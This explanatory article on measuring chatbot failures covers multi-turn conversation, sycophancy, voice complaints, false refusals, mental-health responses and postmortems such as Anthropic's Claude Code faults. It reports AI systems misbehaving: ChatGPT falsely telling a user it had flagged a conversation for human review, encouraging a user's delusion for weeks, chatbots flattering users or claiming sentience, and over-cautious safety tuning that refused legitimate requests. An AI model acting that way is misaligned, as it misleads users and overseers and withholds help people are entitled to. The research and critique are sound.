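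Average length is a poor way to find overlong replies. In *SlopBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical reply was 28% below the maximum length requested, yet the model had the worst score for excess length. Three of its 1,120 replies exceeded 2,000 words when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70. Capping each reply's effect on the score would have lowered it from 19.2 to 8.3. Counting the replies that exceed a limit shows whether a model is generally wordy or occasionally fails to stop.

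## Failures of conversational quality

A reply can be in the right language, neatly formatted and harmless, and still be bad conversation. For example, a user might write, "My sister is bringing her baby on Saturday. What should I cook?" and the chatbot might suggest purées. The chatbot has misread the request, but a program that checks spelling, language or layout won't detect the error. To count failures like this, a team needs to define them in terms of what the user wanted and what came earlier in the conversation.

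### Older schemes

Google researchers evaluated Meena, a chatbot from 2020, by asking people whether each reply made sense in context (sensibleness) and whether it was specific to that context (specificity). If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark. A single quality score could rate a bland chatbot and an erratic one equally, though they need opposite corrections. Because a reply can be sensible and specific but still dull, Google added a rating for interestingness when it evaluated LaMDA, Meena's successor.

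In 2021, Higashinaka and colleagues published a taxonomy of 17 errors, arranged by how much a reader has to know to recognize each one. A reader can spot a grammatical error from the reply alone, but needs the user's last message to spot an ignored question and may need the whole conversation to spot a contradiction. Recognizing other errors, such as rudeness, requires knowledge of social norms. The arrangement is still useful for setting up an LLM judge, since a judge that receives only the last exchange can't find a contradiction with something the chatbot wrote ten turns earlier.

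ABC-Eval, which Finch and colleagues published in 2023, replaces grades with yes-or-no labels for behaviours in each chatbot turn, such as ignoring the user, contradicting itself or showing empathy. Two people who both give a conversation 3 out of 5 may have different faults in mind. The labels let researchers count how often each behaviour occurs, regardless of how much a particular grader minds it.

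### Definitions a team can count

Those schemes date from a time when chatbots often wrote nonsense. For current models, a team might start with definitions like these:

| Failure mode | Definition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the request | The reply answers a different question from the one the user evidently meant | Share of conversations in which the user's next message corrects the model's interpretation |
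| Dropping an instruction | The reply breaks a request that still applies | Violations as a share of the replies to which the instruction applied |
| Forgetting earlier turns | The reply contradicts information the user gave earlier, or asks for it again | Accuracy on questions that depend on an early turn, compared with the same questions when the information is recent |
| Templated reply | The reply repeats a phrase or pattern that occurs across many replies | Share of replies that match a list of templates |
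| Preachy reply | The reply moralizes or lectures when the user did not ask for moral advice | Share of replies that an LLM judge flags |
| Excess length | The reply contains more than the user asked for or needs | Share of replies over a limit suited to the request |
| Breaking character | The reply conflicts with the description of the character | Share of replies with a violation when testers challenge the character |
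| Flattery (sycophancy) | The reply puts the user's opinions or self-image ahead of accuracy or useful judgment | How often the answer changes when only the user's stated opinion changes |

One reply can fit several rows. If a user creates a gruff sailor who speaks in short sentences, and the sailor delivers a long lecture on the dangers of rum, the reply breaks character and is also preachy and too long. The shares for different failure modes therefore can't be added up to give the share of bad replies.

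Small differences in definition or sampling can change a measured failure rate a lot. Nie and colleagues report that preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18% across Meta's 15 versions, according to an LLM judge. They also report a "non-preachy rate" of 92.6%, which would leave 7.4% preachy. The two figures can't describe the same replies under the same definition, so the judge's instructions or the prompts presumably differed.

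### Breaking character

Meta uses the term "steerability" for a model's ability to follow a character's description. To measure it, staff and outside experts chatted with the characters and mildly challenged them, and an LLM judge looked for violations. These included adopting the wrong tone, losing a personality trait and refusing to discuss a suitable topic. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, with a temporary rise at version 5. On a broader set of prompts, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

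One likely reason for the gap is that the first test closely resembled the training, in which Meta's annotators also challenged characters, marked replies that broke the description and rewrote replies when both alternatives failed. The model may have improved most in that kind of conversation. The two results also cover different versions, so violations could have become more common again after version 8. Running versions 8 and 15 on both sets would distinguish these explanations. A manager who saw only the 5.8% might think the problem was nearly solved, although about one reply in six on the broader set still broke an instruction.

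Staying in character is also different from following instructions in general. By version 7, Meta's model had become much better at playing a character, but it still scored slightly lower than the Llama model that Meta started from on IFEval, a public test of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Version 7 scored 84.8%, and the Llama model had scored 87.5%.

### Losing the thread

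Models often do worse when a user explains a task over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured this by giving models the same tasks both in a single message and through a simulated user who revealed the details a piece at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user may mention the melting last. A model that answers before then will probably say three hours, and may build on that mistake when it learns about the melting.

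The researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. Scores averaged 39% lower when the details of a task were split across several messages. Splitting the tasks also meant rewording them, but the rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original score.

A model's average score can fall because the model has become less able or less consistent. To separate the two causes, Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times in each form. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same conversational task differed by about 50 points out of 100.

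Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks scored from 0 to 1 and found losses ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on single messages but lost more than Luna, so single-message tests are a poor guide to which model will lose the least in conversation.

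Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that an early guess is reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive answers. They think the failures occur because the model misunderstands the user. It may take a fragment such as "for six people" as approval of what it has just written, when the user meant it as a correction. They propose having a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear instruction before the main model answers.

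Liu and colleagues' point about misunderstood fragments is more convincing than their claim that the conversation often lacks the necessary information. That claim may be true of real users, but it can't explain the original result, since the simulated user had supplied every detail by the end.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its later ones worse. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Tasks that involved calling software functions improved greatly, while programming got worse, perhaps because the model needed its earlier code. The average score rose by only 0.027. Deleting old replies from every conversation would therefore be a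 crude remedy.

Repeating the user's details helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received all the details in a single message and 59.1 when they were spread across several messages. When each new message repeated everything the user had said so far, it scored 65.3. A full recap at the end raised the score to 76.6, but a real system can't predict which message will be the last.

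For chatbots that look up documents, a follow-up such as "and for children?" makes a poor search query, even when its meaning is clear from the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question into pieces changed which documents the search returned, and that none of the search methods it tested removed the loss.

Users also change their minds, and the model then has to stop following the earlier request. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations with varying amounts of outdated information and found that the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount grew. Giving the model a correct statement of the user's final wishes helped, but scores stayed below those for a single message. Models can also lose information that still matters, and some lose more than others. *MIRAGE* (2026)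 tests whether models still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, and reports retention of 94.0% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user never wandered off the subject and always supplied enough information. Liu and colleagues object that the simulated user didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas many real people would. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. This supports the general finding, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

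A team that builds its own simulated users should check that they behave like people, because a model that is good at a task may still be bad at playing a user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question and then write the user's next message. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems but, at temperature 0, almost never wrote a plausible follow-up. A common mistake was to repeat the original question. The models had no instructions on how to play a user, so a well-prompted simulator may do better.

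### Flattery

Sycophancy is harder to define because agreeing with a user is often correct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three existing tests, each of which measures a different part of the problem.

SycEval measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer. The relevant figure is the rate of regressive sycophancy, the share of correct answers that the model abandons for wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 100 of 120 questions right, then under pressure switches 10 of those answers to wrong ones and corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes. Only the 10 switches to wrong answers are failures, so the rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%.

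An older test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with opinions the user has expressed about politics, philosophy or language technology. The raw rate needs a baseline, because if users are evenly split on a policy, a model that always supports it will agree with half of them without flattering anyone. Asking the same question with opposite user opinions shows whether the model changes its answer to suit the user.

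*ELEPHANT* (2025) deals with personal advice, where there may be no correct answer. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person values. Suppose a user who missed a friend's wedding asks how to get the friend to apologize for being angry. A sycophantic reply might tell the user their hurt is completely justified (validation), avoid giving clear guidance (indirectness), or help them demand the apology without questioning whether the friend owes one (framing). *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists a fourth dimension, moral sycophancy, or siding with whichever party to a dispute is asking.

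Validation is the least reliable of these signs of failure. Comforting someone whose father has died preserves their face, but nobody would want a chatbot to stop doing it. *FIGS* (2026) therefore aims to measure sycophancy over several turns without penalizing empathy. Even human raters find the two hard to separate. In studies with 877 participants, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) consistently found a positive correlation between ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy and ratings of its empathy.

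Some users keep pressing a model until it gives in. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which tests how models respond to sustained pressure. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the benchmark measures how many turns pass before the model first changes its position and how many times it changes position overall. In a debate with no settled answer, though, a model may change its position because the user made a good argument. Comparing how models respond to users who give reasons and to users who only insist would help distinguish persuasion from giving in to pressure.

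None of these tests measures how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for those in which people wanted personal guidance. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (criteria quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A team that tested only whether the model abandoned correct facts would have missed the areas where sycophancy was most common. After Anthropic trained on data about relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7's rate in that area was half that of Opus 4.6.

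### Voice

Speech adds failures that text can't have. For Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, 776 people each talked for ten minutes with one of seven voice models. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal such as booking a flight. Of the 741 who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. GPT-5.2 derived 25 types of complaint from these comments and assigned each comment to one or more types:

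| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failed task | 23.7% |
| Slow response | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too much detail | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood intent | 13.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |

Of the 621 comments, 56.7% mentioned at least one of three conversational problems: robotic speech, stilted conversation or too much detail. That is about 45% of all 776 conversations. Gan and colleagues also give a figure of 78.9%, but it counts a comment twice if it mentions two of the problems.

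Some of the complaints concern sound, such as a monotone voice or an audio glitch. Others concern faults that are worse in speech than in text. Listeners can't skim a long reply or a numbered list as readers can. Delay is also more noticeable in speech, and the test software added to the delay by waiting for two seconds of silence before treating the user's turn as finished, which would have made every model seem slow.

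The fault may also lie outside the language model. Users complained of robotic speech in 50.6% of dissatisfied comments about GPT-4o-mini, which needed separate programs to transcribe their speech and read its replies aloud. The figure for GPT-4o-mini-audio, which produces speech directly, was 40.2%. But 30.9% of that model's critics complained that its voice or language was inconsistent, and users rated their satisfaction with it at only 3.69 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.51 for GPT-4o-mini.

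The most common complaint was about the voice, but ratings of naturalness had the lowest correlation with overall satisfaction of the four aspects people rated, at 0.63, compared with 0.78 for effectiveness at the task. GPT-4o-audio drew the most complaints about delay and still had the highest satisfaction. A team that fixed problems strictly in order of complaints might work on the voice first, even though users cared more about getting the flight booked.

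Only 2.3% of the 621 comments mentioned too much agreement, and 1.9% mentioned lost context. Ten minutes may be too short for a model to lose much context, and users tend to like flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### When users disagree

Participants in the voice study wanted different things. One would have liked "a little side chatter", while others lost track because the replies were too long. People can also dislike one part of a behaviour and enjoy another. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* divides sycophancy into three parts. Its participants tended to view excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, but the results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

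Nie and colleagues tested how such disagreement affects training. Three annotators judged each preference pair in a set from Meta's traffic. The team trained reward models on different versions of these labels and checked how often the models predicted the annotators' choices. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, training seemed to achieve almost nothing, raising the accuracy of one type of reward model from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, that type's accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, whether or not the training labels had been unanimous.

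This suggests that a team can train on one label per example, even if the labels conflict, but should pay for several opinions on each test example. However, the unanimous pairs leave out cases where tastes differ, so a model could score well on those pairs and still annoy a large minority of users.

When annotators disagree about a reply, a team first has to find out what they disagree about. If two annotators differ over whether a reply is preachy because one counts health warnings and the other doesn't, a clearer definition will settle it. If they agree on what the reply does but only one of them minds, no definition will help, but the team can keep both labels, record who gave them and check whether the disagreement varies with language, age or the purpose of the conversation.

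Averaging users' preferences is often a bad compromise. If 60% of users want a one-sentence answer and 40% want a full explanation, a medium-length answer may satisfy neither group, and always giving the short one fails the 40%. It is better to choose the length based on the user's request or a saved setting. Meta's characters work this way to some extent, because bluntness is a fault in a gentle character but correct in one whose description calls for it.

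User votes shouldn't decide whether a chatbot is accurate or gives honest criticism, since many users will prefer a comforting falsehood. If someone asks about a business plan that will lose money, the chatbot should say that it will. It can be warm or brisk about this, depending on the user.

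## Safety failures, including mishandled distress and false refusals

A chatbot can mishandle a sensitive request by answering when it should decline or by declining when it should answer. For example, a parent whose toddler has opened a bottle of a common painkiller and a person thinking about suicide may both ask, in the same words, how much of it is dangerous. The parent needs an answer at once, while the person thinking about suicide needs a different response. Making the model more cautious across the board will therefore protect some users and fail others.

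### Measuring both errors

Anthropic attributes this trade-off to training. A model trained to be more helpful may also become more likely to behave harmfully, and one trained too hard to be harmless may withhold harmless information. A team that measures only one of these errors can improve its score by making the other worse, since a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer.

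Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and should decline 1,000 of them. The old model answers 10% of those 1,000 and refuses 5% of the legitimate requests. A more cautious model answers 3% and refuses 20%. Harmful answers fall from 100 to 30, but false refusals rise from about 50,000 to about 200,000, or more than 2,000 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That may be justified if the harmful answers could help someone kill, but not if they are merely rude.

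Measuring both errors requires at least two sets of prompts. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic uses three: requests that are clearly concerning, harmless ones on topics such as prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. The best response to an ambiguous request is often something between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to help as far as safety allows, perhaps by giving a partial or general answer.

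A model that gets better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones can reduce both unsafe answers and false refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra made a Pareto improvement on earlier models, gaining on one measure without losing on the other. OpenAI also found it less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would not include.

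In conversations from Meta's internal tool, the false refusal rate of its chatbots peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and settled at about 20% by version 15. On user traffic, the rate fell from over 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues attribute such peaks to over-cautious safety tuning, which later versions corrected. The tuning may also help explain why version 5 broke character more often, because the judge counted refusing a suitable topic as a violation.

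The gap between 20% and 5% probably reflects differences in the prompts. Meta used its internal tool partly to collect safety data, so those conversations are likely to contain more borderline requests. It is harder to tell whether harmful answers became more common as false refusals fell, because none of the twelve measures Nie and colleagues chart across the 15 versions is a rate of harmful answers. A model could pass Meta's safety checks and still give harmful answers more often than the previous version.

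### Defining distress and counting it

Both errors do more harm when the user is in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce such errors by updating GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update, released on 3 October 2025, covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

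OpenAI did this work in five steps. It first defined the problem by mapping the types of potential harm, then began to measure them using test prompts, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health and safety experts then reviewed the definitions and policies. Next, OpenAI changed the model through post-training and changed the product by widening access to crisis hotlines, sending sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks in long sessions. Finally, it measured again to see whether the changes had worked and what still needed improvement.

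OpenAI writes its definitions as guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each describes the features of a sensitive conversation and of good and bad replies to it, so a labeller must judge both the user's state and the model's response. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that interferes with relationships, well-being or obligations.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT discusses the delusion without confirming it. It acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers some calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

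More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses to prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of different models' responses or gave general advice.

OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations were:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
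|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

According to Santa Clara University, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person may show several signs. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. At rates this low, false alarms can easily distort an estimate, and OpenAI warns that its numbers may change substantially as its methods improve.

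These figures measure how often users showed signs of distress. OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT handled that distress badly.

### Three results for one update

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Area | Fall in failing responses in production | Compliance on a hard test, before and after | Fall in undesired responses, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
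| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

For mental-health conversations, the largest gain was on the hard test, where failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The drop was 65% in production and 39% according to the experts.

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. The production figure covers challenging conversations with real users. OpenAI built the hard test, which has more than 1,000 conversations, around cases its existing models were getting wrong (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). As with Meta's hard Hindi prompts, this makes the older model look worse than it was in ordinary use. A new model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would also have scored higher.

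The graders also differed. Software scored the hard test against the same taxonomies OpenAI had used to teach the model, so the 92% is good evidence that the model learned the written standard. The clinicians' ratings are a better check on whether that standard produces replies a professional would approve of.

The baselines also differ. The production and hard-test figures compare the October model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, but the experts compared it with the older GPT-4o. heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* notes that the reason for the switch is unclear. Using GPT-4o should, if anything, have made the experts' figure larger, because OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would leave about 0.75 × 0.35, or 26%, of GPT-4o's poor responses,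 which is a drop of 74%, but the experts found barely half that.

The October model did better in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content scored in the addendum. The addendum gives no score for false refusals or for overreaction, such as offering a crisis line to a student who writes that an exam is killing them, so the published tests don't show whether the new model avoids these mistakes.

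### What disagreement among clinicians means for a target

When two clinicians judged whether the same response was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This limits how high a score any model can reach. Suppose that every response really is either good or bad, and that each clinician independently judges it correctly with probability *a*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

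agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, *a* is about 0.85, so a single clinician would reject about 15% of a perfect model's responses. A target of 95% approval by individual clinicians would therefore make little sense, and a model that met it might only have learned those raters' preferences.

Rating errors also make an improvement look smaller. Suppose the true failure rate fell from 40% to 14%, a reduction of 65%. Clinicians who were right 85% of the time would mark 43% of the old responses and 25% of the new ones as failures, an apparent reduction of 42%. Rating errors alone could explain most of the gap between the production figure and the experts' 39%. OpenAI has not published the failure rates behind the 39%, so this remains a guess.

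Some of the 74% agreement is also due to chance. Kappa would be 0.48 if clinicians rejected half the responses, but 0.19 if they rejected a fifth.

More ratings per response would reduce random error but wouldn't settle disagreements about values or clinical practice. One psychiatrist might want the chatbot to give a hotline number immediately, while another might fear this would end the conversation too soon. A team has to choose a policy for such cases and record that experts differ. It can set a strict target for responses that nearly all clinicians judge the same way, such as those that confirm a delusion.

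### Failures that build up over a conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A test that stopped after the first exchange would miss the later failure.

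In other long conversations, the harm comes from repetition, and no single reply stands out. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a form of mathematics that could bring down the internet. ChatGPT encouraged the belief for about three weeks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours and that Brooks gave up the belief with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

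Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript. He ran parts of it through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released two months before the episode to study users' emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

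These percentages are not compared with those for ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot may often agree with a user who is right. But a count over a whole conversation is much stronger evidence than one flagged message. If 30% of messages in ordinary chats were flagged, a single flag would mean little, but 170 flags in 200 messages would be extraordinary. A team could rank conversations by their share of flagged messages and have people read the highest-ranked ones, though some would be harmless.

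Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this behaviour, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time. OpenAI replied to Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement Nolan quotes doesn't mention the classifiers.

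In the same transcript, ChatGPT also claimed to have taken an action it hadn't, a more serious version of a failure from the cooking example. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and repeated the claim hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. A user who believed the claim might have stopped looking for help. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who first told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. His emails described the failure and its effects directly, so routing them to a safety team would not have required a classifier.

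*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) supports the view that Brooks's experience was not unique. It examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. In every participant's logs, the chatbot had professed romantic love or strong friendship and had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Conversations with such messages were twice as long as those without. The messages may have kept people talking, but they are also more likely to appear in a longer conversation. Since all 19 participants had reported harm, the study can't show how often the same messages leave users unharmed.

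### Connecting earlier signs to later requests

A request that looks harmless on its own can be worrying given what the user said earlier. For example, someone might rage about a former colleague on Monday and ask in a new chat on Thursday when that colleague's office closes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognize such patterns within a conversation and across several.

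A model trained for safety reasoning links separate chats by writing short factual notes called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long its contents should be considered relevant.

In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case most responses would still be unsafe.

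The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat a later, innocent question as a threat. OpenAI checked whether the summaries harmed ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without them. This result is reassuring about general quality, but it is weak evidence on false refusals because few everyday chats would involve a serious safety concern. A more demanding test would measure how ChatGPT handles harmless requests from people whose past conversations had produced a summary.

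OpenAI has also changed how it tests long conversations. Many earlier tests supplied a fixed conversation and graded only the final reply. In the newer tests, a simulated user responds to the model's replies, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that August's update to ChatGPT, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a self-harm score of 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. If violations were independent, the chance of ten replies without a violation would have fallen from 71% to 35%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both chances higher, but a per-message score still understates the risk to a person in a long conversation.

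OpenAI did not see the same decline in its tests with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so they may have exposed a weakness that rarely appears in real conversations. The tests with real users may also have been too small to detect a change in something so rare.

### Relying on a company's own figures

Outsiders can't repeat the production measurements, because only OpenAI has the conversations. In a commentary for Georgetown Law (2025), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, all former US consumer-protection officials, criticized the October account for not describing in detail how OpenAI identified problematic exchanges or explaining why it left out conditions such as substance abuse. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether those clinicians could influence decisions that affected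 revenue. In their view, occasional blog posts with measures the company had chosen were no substitute for regular, consistent disclosure.

OpenAI's October account answers some of these objections. The company explained that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. Some clinicians wrote ideal responses, so they probably had a role before the model was finished, although the commentary suggests they only evaluated it afterward. The objection about method is stronger, because without the taxonomies, the starting failure rate and the classifier's error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful responses the 65% reduction prevented.

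Another problem, Adler says in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, is that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. OpenAI's later reports are a partial exception. OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, and has published some declines. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, released weeks after the October account, did slightly worse than the October model in both areas. But these scores come from hard tests, and OpenAI cautions against comparing them between reports because the tests and graders change, so they can't replace regular figures on failure rates in live use.

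Independent researchers can test the chat apps that the public uses, though they rarely do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each to measure whether chatbots encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and compared the chat apps with the API. OpenAI runs its hard safety tests without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt. Both companies do this to see how the model itself behaves, so their scores may overstate or understate how well the public product responds to a user in distress.

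## Tracing a failure to its cause

A bad answer from the public product may come from the model's weights or from the parts around them, such as the system prompt or the serving software. Checking those parts first can avoid an expensive retraining when the fault is in a setting.

### Checking the system before the model

To reproduce a failure, an engineer replays the trace up to the user's last message, with the same model version, system prompt, settings, memories and search results. The engineer samples perhaps 20 replies in case the failure is intermittent. If the failure recurs, the engineer can test possible causes in minutes. If it doesn't, the replay may have differed from the original in a way that mattered, such as a missing memory or a different server.

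Live traffic can help locate the cause of a failure. A fault in the weights should start when the company releases new weights and appear in every product that uses them. If complaints begin on a day with no release, or come from phone app users but not from developers who call the model from their own software through the API, the cause is more likely to be something around the model. Splitting the traffic by setting, such as whether memory is on, can narrow the search further. These comparisons give only clues, because people use different products for different things. Running the same prompts through the app and the API removes that difference.

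The engineer then changes one layer at a time. Suppose a company releases new weights and a new system prompt on the same day, and the share of incomplete answers rises from 4% to 19%. Running the same prompts through all four combinations might give these rates:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 5% |
| New weights | 5% | 19% |

If restoring either the old prompt or the old weights fixes the problem, the failure comes from combining the new prompt with the new weights. An engineer who tried only one of these fixes would blame whichever layer they had changed. The new model may, for example, follow an instruction to be brief that the old one mostly ignored, in which case rewriting the instruction is the easiest fix.

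### Three faults in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its coding tool, was giving worse answers. The company quickly confirmed that the API and the serving software were working normally, which left the layers that Claude Code adds around the model. In its April postmortem, Anthropic traces the reports to three changes, which also affected two related products:

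| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

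Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had meant slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the change in an in-product notice and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default after users said they would rather choose lower effort for simple tasks.

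A programming error had deleted the reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can later see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a user is away for long enough, so Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. Instead, the software removed it again on every later turn, and Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this is why users complained of reaching their usage limits too soon, which had seemed to be an unrelated problem.

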